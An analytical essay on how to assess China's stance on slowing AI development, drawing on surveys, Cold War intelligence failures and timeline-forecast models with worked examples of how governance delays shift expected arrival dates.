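Two organisations that follow Chinese AI policy reject the idea that Beijing is indifferent. Kendra Schaefer argued on Trivium's podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. She thinks the dismissive response hid how much AI regulation Beijing was already planning. A major security incident might change its policy on open models, but she expects officials would keep the details to themselves, as they did with COVID-19.

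Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, said in Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. His earlier *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S* rejected the argument that Americans need not bother with safety because China does not. Concordia promotes international cooperation on AI safety and Trivium sells advice on Chinese policy, so neither would gain from finding that Beijing's statements mean nothing. But Tse's claim about experts matches what Logogram found in Chinese sources, and Schaefer's claim explains both the hostile editorials and the safety framework.

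Neither answer implies that Chinese developers would slow down. A government can fear rogue AI and conclude that it should monitor and test its own models and strengthen its defences against American ones. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, took roughly this position in September, when he warned that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models endangered China's critical infrastructure. Distrust of the Americans proposing a slowdown also explains less of China's opposition as time passes. By the time China's advisers spoke in Hong Kong in December, Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed training runs, which showed much more commitment than an essay. The advisers still rejected a general slowdown. This suggests that they object to slowing down as well as to the Americans who propose it.

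### How Washington looks from Beijing

An analyst in Beijing who tried to work out what American leaders believe would have at least as much trouble. President Biden's officials pushed for talks on AI safety while tightening controls on chip exports. According to Gewirtz, who worked for Biden, Beijing at first rebuffed them, then decided that discussing the subject had little downside. Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials in the next administration openly mocked AI safety, and the United States lost interest in talks. In spring 2026, after Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, the administration became willing to discuss the subject.

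Gewirtz thinks officials changed their minds because a danger that had seemed theoretical had become immediate. A Chinese analyst could just as reasonably suspect that Washington began to worry about the risks of such models when it realised that China would have one within a year. The administration's later actions support both readings. In June it blocked only foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest models, which looks like protecting an advantage. Over the summer it asked OpenAI to stagger a release so that officials could test the model first, which constrained an American company at home.

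The US government's statements in September would not have helped an analyst judge its views on AI. Trump rejected any regulation to control the pace of AI, and before the end of the month he signed the White House Accord with six companies. The analyst would have to decide whether the accord showed new concern about AI or was a way to avoid binding rules. Since no court can enforce it, the accord is weak evidence of concern until an outside auditor reports a problem and a company loses money by fixing it.

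The analyst might also treat American companies and the American government as one actor. Global Times described Amodei's proposal as a way to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony", although the US government had rejected the proposal too. Americans make the same mistake when they quote a DeepSeek founder to show what Xi wants.

American disagreement about timelines gives Chinese officials a further reason for doubt. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, complains in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that he has been hearing that AGI is two years away since he began working on AI governance in 2017. A Chinese official who agrees with Ding can reject a slowdown without being reckless, because he expects to have time to deal with the danger later. More evidence that AI is close to improving itself might persuade him, but assurances about American motives would not.

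### What AI researchers expect

Surveys can include people who never give speeches, and everyone answers the same question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues, 2018), the best-known survey of AI researchers, reported when 352 researchers, asked in 2016, expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Together, they gave this a 50% chance of happening within 45 years, but the figure was 30 years for respondents from Asia and 74 for those from North America. Respondents from China and the United States were slightly further apart, at 28 and 76 years.

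The survey is weak evidence that China expects AGI sooner and is therefore in more of a hurry. The researchers classified respondents by where they had taken their first degree, so a Beijing graduate working at Google counted as Asian, and many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad. The survey went to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and only 21% replied. No one was chosen for a role in Chinese policy.

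The answers also depended heavily on wording. The combined estimate was 45 years when the survey asked when machines would be able to do every task, but about 120 years when it asked some respondents about every occupation instead. That difference is larger than the gap between Asia and North America, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. The respondents probably did not have firm beliefs about the date.

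Later rounds suggest that the split has at least narrowed. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the combined estimate for the question about tasks fell to 2047, 24 years away. The Asian group had given a date only one year earlier in 2016, so North Americans had probably brought their estimates forward by decades, unless the new sample included almost none of them. The combined figure does not show whether a smaller regional gap remains.

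Other evidence even suggests a reversal. Huang Tiejun has consistently predicted AGI for around 2045, and Chan finds that Chinese technology leaders now give longer timelines than American ones. This does not refute the 2016 survey, because founders and conference authors are different populations, but it makes the survey an unsuitable basis for describing Chinese expectations today.

### What the public says

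*How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey conducted in 25 countries in early 2025. Half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Across the countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Foreign publics therefore have more confidence in the EU, which has few frontier developers, than in the United States or China, which together have most of them.

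Pew did not survey China, but the polling company Ipsos did in 2024. It found that 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans, according to figures Stanford's AI Index published the following year. If the gap is real, Chinese leaders face less public pressure to slow down than American leaders do. But four kinds of error could account for part of the gap.

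The first is sampling. Ipsos recruits respondents online, and in middle-income countries people who join online panels tend to be more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. They may also use AI more and like it better.

Translation can change what a survey question means. If a survey asked Chinese people about 通用人工智能, which can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", some would think of superhuman machines and others of a versatile chatbot. If it asked about AI *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", researchers could mistake opinions on data leaks for opinions on rogue AI. Survey firms usually have a second translator turn the questionnaire back into the original language, but this can miss an ambiguity that exists only in the Chinese.

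Respondents may also censor themselves, particularly if enthusiasm for AI sounds like support for government policy. Researchers can estimate how much they do so with a list experiment. They show half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without any individual revealing an opinion on it. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. People probably feel freer to criticise AI than the party, so the error for AI should be smaller, but it may not be zero.

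Finally, people in different countries use rating scales differently. Some avoid the ends of a scale, some tend to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out, and some call a situation "good" that others would call "fair".

### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray, Salomon and colleagues (2004) developed a correction for this last problem in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Respondents rate their own situation and then several short descriptions of other people, called anchoring vignettes. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the ratings show how people use the scale differently.

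King and his colleagues tested this by asking people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their government did. Chinese respondents claimed more influence than Mexicans, though Mexico had just voted out a party that had ruled for about 70 years. The researchers then compared each person's answer with their ratings of the people in the vignettes. More than 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own influence below that of a man who could not vote and suffered in silence without clean water. After the researchers corrected for these ratings, their estimate of political influence was higher for the Mexicans than for the Chinese.

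The same method could compare how much control people think their governments have over AI. Suppose a survey asks engineers in two countries to rate this from 1 (none) to 5 (complete), then to rate three imaginary governments:

- A learns about a new model when the public does.
- B receives the developer's test results but cannot block a release.
- C runs its own tests and can block a release.

Three vignettes give seven possible positions, numbered 1 (below A), 2 (equal to A), 3 (between A and B) and so on up to 7 (above C). The table shows one invented answer from each country.

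| | Own government | A | B | C | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer in country 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 (equal to B) |
| Engineer in country 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 (between B and C) |

The first engineer gives a higher rating but describes a weaker government. Someone who compared only the raw scores would get the order wrong.

The correction assumes that each respondent uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for their own situation, and that people in both countries understand the vignettes alike. The second assumption could fail if "can block a release" makes an American think of a court order and a Chinese engineer think of a phone call from an official. Vignettes also don't correct for self-censorship. An engineer who is afraid to criticise his own government can rate the imaginary governments honestly and still inflate his rating of his own, so a survey in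 China would also need a list experiment.

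## Testing a judgement against past errors about rival states

Governments have made estimates like these about rival states for decades, and archives and defectors have since revealed how wrong some of them were. Three cases are especially useful for AI because, in each, outsiders knew that the rival had capable scientists but misjudged what its leaders had decided to build. They overestimated the danger in two cases and underestimated it in the third.

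### The German atomic bomb, 1939–45

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that such weapons might be possible. Its only evidence about Germany was that the Germans had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines they had seized, and that a senior official's son was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium research.

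Germany did start a uranium project in 1939, as the scientists believed, but they misjudged how far Hitler's government would take it. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl write in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons.

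Allied scientists had assumed that German leaders would see the same promise in a bomb as they did. Intelligence analysts call this error mirror-imaging. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, written for fellow CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) warns against filling gaps in knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as one's own would. German physicists also judged their rivals by themselves. In August 1945 the British were secretly recording ten captured German scientists when news of Hiroshima arrived. Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe the Americans had built an atomic bomb, because he and his colleagues had thought their own research was ahead.

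The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, used 0.4% of US economic output in 1944. Belfield and Ruhl argue that it also made nuclear weapons arrive sooner and gave the Soviet Union secrets to steal. But they think the scientists, given how little they knew in 1942, were right to push for it, because even a modest chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb was a strong reason to act.

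In November 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because the threat of a German bomb had been his reason for joining, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Once a government has started a large programme because of an estimate, correcting the estimate may not stop it.

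### The missile gap, 1957–61

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, reports that the agency's analysts had accepted this claim as fact by June. Many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough missiles to destroy US bombers on the ground.

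The table shows how many Soviet ICBM launchers US intelligence services expected by mid-1963. The actual number was 91.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | 350 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | about 250 | 75–125 |

The error for mid-1961 was proportionally much larger. In February 1960 the services forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 launchers by then, and it had four. The revised estimate of September 1961, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, was still too high. Most of the services put current strength at 10 to 25 launchers, and the Air Force put it at about 50. Belfield and Ruhl quote the former nuclear adviser Daniel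 Ellsberg as saying that this estimate counted "exactly four" Soviet missiles, but analysts established that number only later, so the truth was less obvious in 1961 than such retellings suggest. Still, it was clear by then that any gap favoured the United States, which had about 40 ICBMs.

American analysts knew that the Soviet Union was still testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and inferred that it would deploy the missile widely. But the SS-6 was cumbersome and could not stay fueled for long, so Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better design.

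There were signs of this decision. In November 1958 a panel of experts predicted 20 to 30 more tests by the following July, but by August there had been only 15. In spring 1960 analysts reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, used information from American contractors to estimate that a force of 500 missiles would require hundreds of thousands of construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them.

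Inlow's calculation shows when a comparison with one's own country is reliable. Soviet engineers needed concrete, railways and workers just as American ones did, so American experience was a good guide to what a large missile force would look like, but a poor guide to whether Soviet leaders wanted one.

Air Force analysts replied that US intelligence was missing the sites. They could have been right, since spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country, but they could have given the same reply after any number of failed searches. In the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* (Office of the Historian), the services acknowledged that they could not identify a single operational site. They based their numbers partly on what they thought Soviet strategists would want. The Army's intelligence chief objected that rejecting the negative evidence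 led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

The same officer thought the Soviet Union had only an emergency ability to fire a few ICBMs in January 1960, but he called it "prudent to assume" for planning purposes that the first operational missiles were ready. Such worst-case planning makes sense for a general deciding how many bombers to keep on alert, but it causes errors when someone later mistakes the planning assumption for the best guess.

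Budgets also influenced the estimates. Parkinson and Potter say that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the services' short-term interests. A high estimate of Soviet missiles strengthened the Air Force's case for more bombers and missiles, and several senators took its side, including John Kennedy, who campaigned for president on the missile gap that year. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, had a reason to prefer low figures, and their figures were the most accurate. An estimate that serves the interests of the people who made it should be checked more closely, but those interests don't show whether it is wrong.

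The United States also lost its best source of evidence at the time because of the controversy. In May 1960, Soviet forces shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 spy plane while he was on a mission to photograph suspected missile sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. The following year, evidence from new satellites and a Soviet officer, Oleg Penkovsky, settled the question. According to Belfield and Ruhl, the unnecessary American sprint hastened today's situation, in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The Soviet force did grow later, so better intelligence would have justified a slower American build-up, but probably not forgoing one.

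### Soviet biological weapons after the 1972 convention

President Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. A British draft had provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators left it out. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, months before signing the convention.

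Many Western officials believed the threat from Soviet biological weapons had largely gone. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis 1999) describes governments that transferred their experts, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. They trusted the Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention, and they may also have been mirror-imaging, or assuming that Moscow thought as they did. Nixon had given the impression that biological weapons were hard to control, and nuclear missiles seemed to make them unnecessary. Even after anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, a senior British official called the biological threat nebulous.

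Closing the intelligence desks made this reassurance hard to correct. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes the standard history, in which Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call US intelligence on the programme in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". Suspicion grew in the 1980s, and in 1986 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged the Soviet effort far too large for any peaceful purpose. But the decisive evidence came only in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. Mikhail Gorbachev then repeatedly denied the programme to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher, though Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove he knew about it.

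By the late 1980s the programme employed more than 60,000 people and had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax, according to Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*. Kenneth Alibek had been second in command of Biopreparat, the programme's nominally civilian arm, until he defected in 1992. CBS News (1998) reported that US officials found him credible on the programme's structure but less reliable on political and military matters he knew secondhand.

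Soviet officials misjudged the Americans too. Davis writes that they did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up its biological weapons. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this disbelief by using a double agent, until mid-1971, to send Moscow false reports that a secret US programme continued.

It is unclear how much harm the false reports did. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) includes a passage in which Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the reports might have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the reports had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both claims could be true if the reports led the Soviet Union to produce more anthrax but did not cause the violation.

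The documents that might settle this are still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that most of the evidence comes from people in the civilian arm, who were not cleared to know about top-level decisions. He also writes that Soviet biology was behind the West's and that scientists used the military's interest to bring genetic engineering into the country, a motive that had little to do with American compliance.

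The American renunciation was a real sacrifice, but it apparently did not convince Moscow. A sacrifice works as a signal only if the other side can see that it is genuine. In 2026 an official in Beijing can read that Anthropic has postponed a training run but cannot look inside the company's data centres, so an honest delay may persuade him much less than Americans expect.

Because Western governments were falsely reassured, the Soviet Union had almost two decades to build its biological weapons programme while they neglected their defences. Yet some later accounts overstated the threat. Davis says that intercontinental missiles with plague warheads were available before 1985. But Leitenberg and Zilinskas, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, found that the Soviets never completed or tested a system for delivering germs on the SS-18, the missile named in such accounts.

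### Why evidence failed to correct the errors

The political scientist Robert Jervis began *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) with the idea that decision-makers fit new information into what they already believe. Air Force analysts thought the Soviet Union wanted superiority, so when they didn't find the launch sites they expected, they concluded that the sites were hidden. A British official thought biological weapons no longer mattered, and an anthrax outbreak beside a military base did not change his mind. Relying on earlier beliefs is often reasonable, because a single surprising report is usually wrong, but it becomes dangerous when people would accept no evidence against the belief.

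Jervis also suggested that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He thought leaders wrongly expected aggression more often than they failed to expect it. The Soviet biological programme shows why an analyst should not discount every warning because of this tendency.

Heuer recommends writing down several explanations and comparing each piece of evidence with all of them. The best explanation is usually the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most support. Continued tests of the Soviet SS-6 missile were consistent with both a plan to deploy hundreds and a plan to deploy a few and learn from them. Analysts treated the tests as their strongest evidence, but the tests could not show which plan Soviet leaders had chosen.

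### How far the comparison with AI holds

Belfield and Ruhl use the German bomb and the missile gap to question warnings of an "AI gap" with China. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily and so lead rivals to spend heavily on capabilities that may be impossible to achieve. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles had a similar effect. But a reader who knows only about the German bomb and the missile gap will learn to distrust alarm and may trust reassurance too much. These cases cannot show how often governments misjudge their rivals, even with the Soviet biological programme added, because people remember the largest errors.

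Software leaves fewer traces than missiles do. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and analysts can estimate its electricity use, but neither method shows which model a developer is training or whether it has postponed the next one. In this respect AI is closer to biology, where the Soviet Union's Biopreparat could hide weapons research in laboratories that looked civilian.

On the other hand, AI developers publish far more than Soviet weapons designers did. Americans can test Chinese open-weight models, which they could not do with the Soviet SS-6 missile in 1960, and developers' papers describe how they train their models. This openness makes another error on the scale of the missile gap less likely for models already released. It helps much less with judging unreleased models or predicting what a company would do if its rivals slowed down. If DeepSeek withholds its most capable models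 under its new policy, foreigners will lose access when they most need to know what Chinese developers can build.

### Five checks to run on an estimate

An adviser in Washington might say that Chinese developers would not slow down even if American ones did. These checks would test that estimate before anyone used it, and an adviser in Beijing could run them on the same claim about American developers.

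1. Separate what people have observed from what they have inferred. Chinese advisers have rejected a general slowdown, and state newspapers have attacked the idea. Nobody has yet observed how Chinese developers behave during a long American slowdown, so that part of the estimate is an inference.

2. Ask what would be visible if the estimate were wrong, and how hard anyone has looked. Suppose satellites have covered half the places where a rival might put missile bases, and the bases are scattered at random. If there are two bases, the chance of seeing neither is 25%. If there are ten, the chance of seeing none is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. A failed search is therefore strong evidence against a large programme and weak evidence against a small one. If nobody has asked Chinese engineers about delays, the lack of reported delays is weak evidence too.

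3. Reverse the countries. Anthropic delayed training despite the White House's "Winning the Race" plan, so Chinese slogans about development cannot prove that Chinese companies will not wait. The adviser needs better evidence.

4. Keep the best guess separate from the planning assumption, and record who benefits from each. A defence official may prudently prepare for no Chinese restraint at all while believing that there is a 25% chance of some. A forecaster should use the 25%. If the adviser works for a company that wants fewer rules or a ministry that wants a larger budget, someone with different interests should look at the same evidence.

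5. For every pledge, ask who would notice if the other side broke it. DeepSeek's promise to withhold some weights deserves more trust than its promise to assess dangers internally, because outsiders could see only the first one broken. If nobody could detect a violation, a signature is little better evidence than a speech, and the estimate should stay almost the same until there is some form of verification.

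## Putting governance norms into a timeline forecast

Forecasters usually express an estimate of another country's norms as a probability, such as a 25% chance that Chinese developers would delay if American ones did. Before adding that number to a published timeline, a forecaster should find out what the timeline already assumes about governance. Many forecasters don't state their assumption, and one leading group changed its own during 2026.

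### What published timelines assume

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, publishes some of the best-known timelines. Until August 2026, its readers could not tell whether its dates allowed for government intervention. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts were adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided that all their forecasts would from then on assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, because they thought this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

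This makes their earlier dates hard to compare with later ones. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. If an April date allowed for some regulation and an August date did not, the two could differ even if the forecaster had learned nothing in between.

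In November the group moved its dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". News of Anthropic's training delay came twenty days later, and a reader has to decide whether the delay is substantial enough to violate that assumption.

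The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. Its panel members could allow for regulation, war or anything else they thought likely, rather than assume AI development at full speed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that, if AGI arrives before 2100, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' median probability that it will arrive before 2100 was 80%, so they put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%.

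The gap between 2027 and 2050 can't be read as the panel's allowance for governance, because the two dates are for different milestones. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas a superhuman AI researcher has to be good at only one job. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's report. Even if every expert had added ten years for regulation, the median without those years would still be about 2040.

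Most of the gap must therefore come from disagreement about the technology. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report is evidence only about automating AI research. Progress towards matching top experts in other fields might still stall for lack of data from those fields. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks AI completes in real work are much shorter than the forecasts imply.

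A forecaster can convert a full-speed forecast into one that allows for governance by averaging over the possible delays. If F(t) is the full-speed probability of arrival by date t, then

P(arrival by t) = sum over d of P(delay of d) × F(t − d)

Suppose the full-speed forecast gives a 20% chance of arrival by the end of June 2027 and 50% by the end of December, and governance has an even chance of delaying arrival by six months. The probability of arrival by the end of December is then 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20%, or 35%. Making the same adjustment to the Forecasting Research Institute's dates would probably count governance twice.

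A slowdown also postpones the date by less than its own length, unless work stops completely. The simplest model in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* can illustrate this. It uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log2[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2 in August and the doubling time at five months, and thought an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months. The formula has no term for governance. If restraint halved the pace for a year, developers would complete 1.2 doublings instead of 2.4. They would need six months at the old pace to make up the difference, so the one-year slowdown causes a governance delay of six months. The delay could be shorter if developers kept buying chips during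 the slowdown and used them afterwards to catch up.

### Scenarios, plans and multipliers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one attempt to include governance explicitly in a forecast. It is a detailed scenario with two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". The endings help readers see what restraint might change, but a timeline also needs a probability for each.

In July 2026 the same group published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. The AI Futures Project says that in this scenario superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays it to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries, with companies in several countries scaling up slowly. The group describes Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction, so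 the 2040 date reflects what it hopes governments will do and is not its forecast.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions, including a 70% chance that regulation would not derail progress, and got 0.4%. Removing the regulation factor would raise the result only to about 0.6%, so governance hardly affected their conclusion.

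A single factor for regulation also doesn't show which country regulates. If American rules stop American developers but Chinese developers carry on, AGI may still arrive by 2043. The factor treats regulation as either preventing AGI by that date or having no effect, though a two-year delay and a twenty-year delay would change a timeline by very different amounts.

### A 2023 forecast of alarm in Washington and Beijing

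In a 2023 post on an online forum, another forecaster asked whether policy elites in the United States and China would become alarmed early enough to agree on limits to dangerous training runs. The forecaster defined a "risk awareness moment" as the point after which people are worried enough about extreme risks that extreme measures become possible, and gave a 44% chance that American elites had already reached it. For Chinese elites, the figure was 54% in the summary and 57% in the main text. In a second scenario, in which alarm was still to come, the forecaster gave a 60% chance of it by 2026.

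The forecaster next estimated how long it would take to act on the alarm. Oliver Guest, a researcher who had studied such agreements, estimated that negotiations would last about four years and thought an agreement would probably come into force within six months. The forecaster used these estimates, allowed another six to twelve months to get inspections working, and concluded that there was at least a 40% chance of an agreement in time to be useful.

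That 40% is a personal judgement. The forecaster gave probabilities and durations for the separate steps but did not calculate the final figure from them. If an agreement requires alarm in both countries, and the two are independent, the chance that both were already alarmed in 2023 was about 0.44 × 0.57, or 25%. The forecaster also set no test for whether elites had become alarmed, so people could still argue today about whether the forecast for 2026 came true.

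Whether these steps would be finished in time depends heavily on when the technology arrives. On this schedule, alarm in 2026 would lead to working inspections in about 2031. That would leave plenty of time if transformative AI arrived in 2045, the median in the review of timelines the forecaster relied on. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the treaty would come about four years too late.

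### Two countries that may or may not delay

A small model shows how one country's norms affect what another country's restraint can achieve. Without delays, country A reaches a given level of AI in year 4 and country B reaches it in year 5. Each country either delays by three years or does not delay. The world reaches that level when the first country does.

| A delays | B delays | A arrives in year | B arrives in year | First arrival |
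|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Yes | No | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| No | Yes | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | 7 | 8 | 7 |

If A delays and B does not, A postpones the first arrival by only one year, because B gets there in year 5. If B delays too, A's restraint postpones it by three years. Let q be the chance that B delays when A does. A's expected gain in years is then

1 × (1 − q) + 3 × q = 1 + 2q

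The gain is 1.2 years if q is 10% and 2.8 years if q is 90%. A forecaster would estimate q from B's laws, its developers' conduct and its leaders' beliefs.

B, by contrast, gains from restraint only if A also delays. If A does not delay, it arrives in year 4 whatever B does. If A does delay, B's restraint moves the first arrival from year 5 to year 7. B's expected gain is therefore 2p years, where p is the chance that A delays. An analyst in Beijing who doubts that American restraint will last can conclude that Chinese restraint would be almost useless, without thinking that the danger is small.

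If each country has a 50% chance of delaying and the two decide independently, all four rows of the table are equally likely. The mean first arrival is year 5.0 and the variance is 1.5. If the two countries always do the same thing, because both react to the same scare or because B copies A, only the top and bottom rows are possible, and the mean is 5.5 and the variance 2.25. Each country's chance of delay is the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't work out the expected date from those chances alone.

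### How much governance widens the forecast

The model so far treats the technical dates as known, which they are not. Suppose that unexpected technical progress or difficulty moves both countries' dates by the same amount, with a standard deviation of three years. The total variance is

technical variance + governance variance + 2 × r × (technical SD) × (governance SD)

where SD is the standard deviation and r is the correlation between the technical date and the time that governance adds to it. With independent countries, the governance variance is 1.5 and its SD is 1.22 years.

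| Assumption about governance | SD of the first arrival, in years |
|---|---|
| No delay possible | 3.00 |
| Countries decide independently, r = 0 | 3.24 |
| Countries always act together, r = 0 | 3.35 |
| Countries decide independently, r = 0.5 | 3.76 |
| Countries decide independently, r = −0.5 | 2.61 |

If governance is independent of the technology, it adds only about three months to the forecast's standard deviation. But A's slowdown still gives the world anywhere from little more than one extra year to nearly three, depending on q. Norms can therefore matter a great deal to a decision even when they barely change the forecast.

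The technical date and the delay from governance could be positively correlated if governments need time to write rules, since a later date would then come with a longer delay. The correlation could be negative if an early date frightens people into acting. In that case governance narrows the forecast, because delays are longest when the technology would otherwise have arrived soonest.

The assumed technical standard deviation of three years also matters. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay published earlier in 2026, gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. With a technical standard deviation of ten years, independent delays would raise the total standard deviation only to 10.07 years. For a forecaster confident about 2027, whose technical standard deviation might be six months, the same delays would raise the total to 1.32 years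 and account for 86% of the variance. So as forecasters become more certain that powerful AI is close, a larger share of their remaining uncertainty should be about how people will respond to it.

### What the leader's head start is worth

A's restraint achieves something without B only because A is ahead. If both countries would delay by d months and B is g months behind, with g less than d, A's expected gain is

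g + q × (d − g)

If g is greater than d, A gains the full d months whatever B does. The next table applies this to a delay of 12 months, using three estimates of how far behind Chinese developers are.

| B's lag | Gain if q = 10% | Gain if q = 50% | Gain if q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.8 months | 8.0 months | 11.2 months |
| 7 months | 7.5 months | 9.5 months | 11.5 months |
| 13 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

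The seven-month lag is Epoch's average for Chinese models. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* took the four-month figure from Epoch's index of capabilities but doubted it, because a four-month gap would imply that a Chinese model had matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview by August, which seemed false. The 13-month figure is ChinaTalk's lower estimate of the lag if Chinese labs could not learn from American models. With a four-month lag, q is the most important number in the calculation, but with a 13-month lag it has no effect on a one-year delay.

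All three rows assume that B's pace does not depend on A's. Suppose B learns from A's new models, as Chinese labs do, so it loses half a month for every month that A delays. With a seven-month lag, a 12-month American delay would move B's date back by six months, so B would arrive 13 months after A's original date. A would gain the full 12 months even if nobody in B chose to wait.

Theft could shorten the lag instead. Lifland and colleagues think that if American developers train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights. The lag for that model could then shrink to weeks. Withholding a finished model from customers is therefore riskier than postponing its training, because its recipe and weights already exist and could be stolen.

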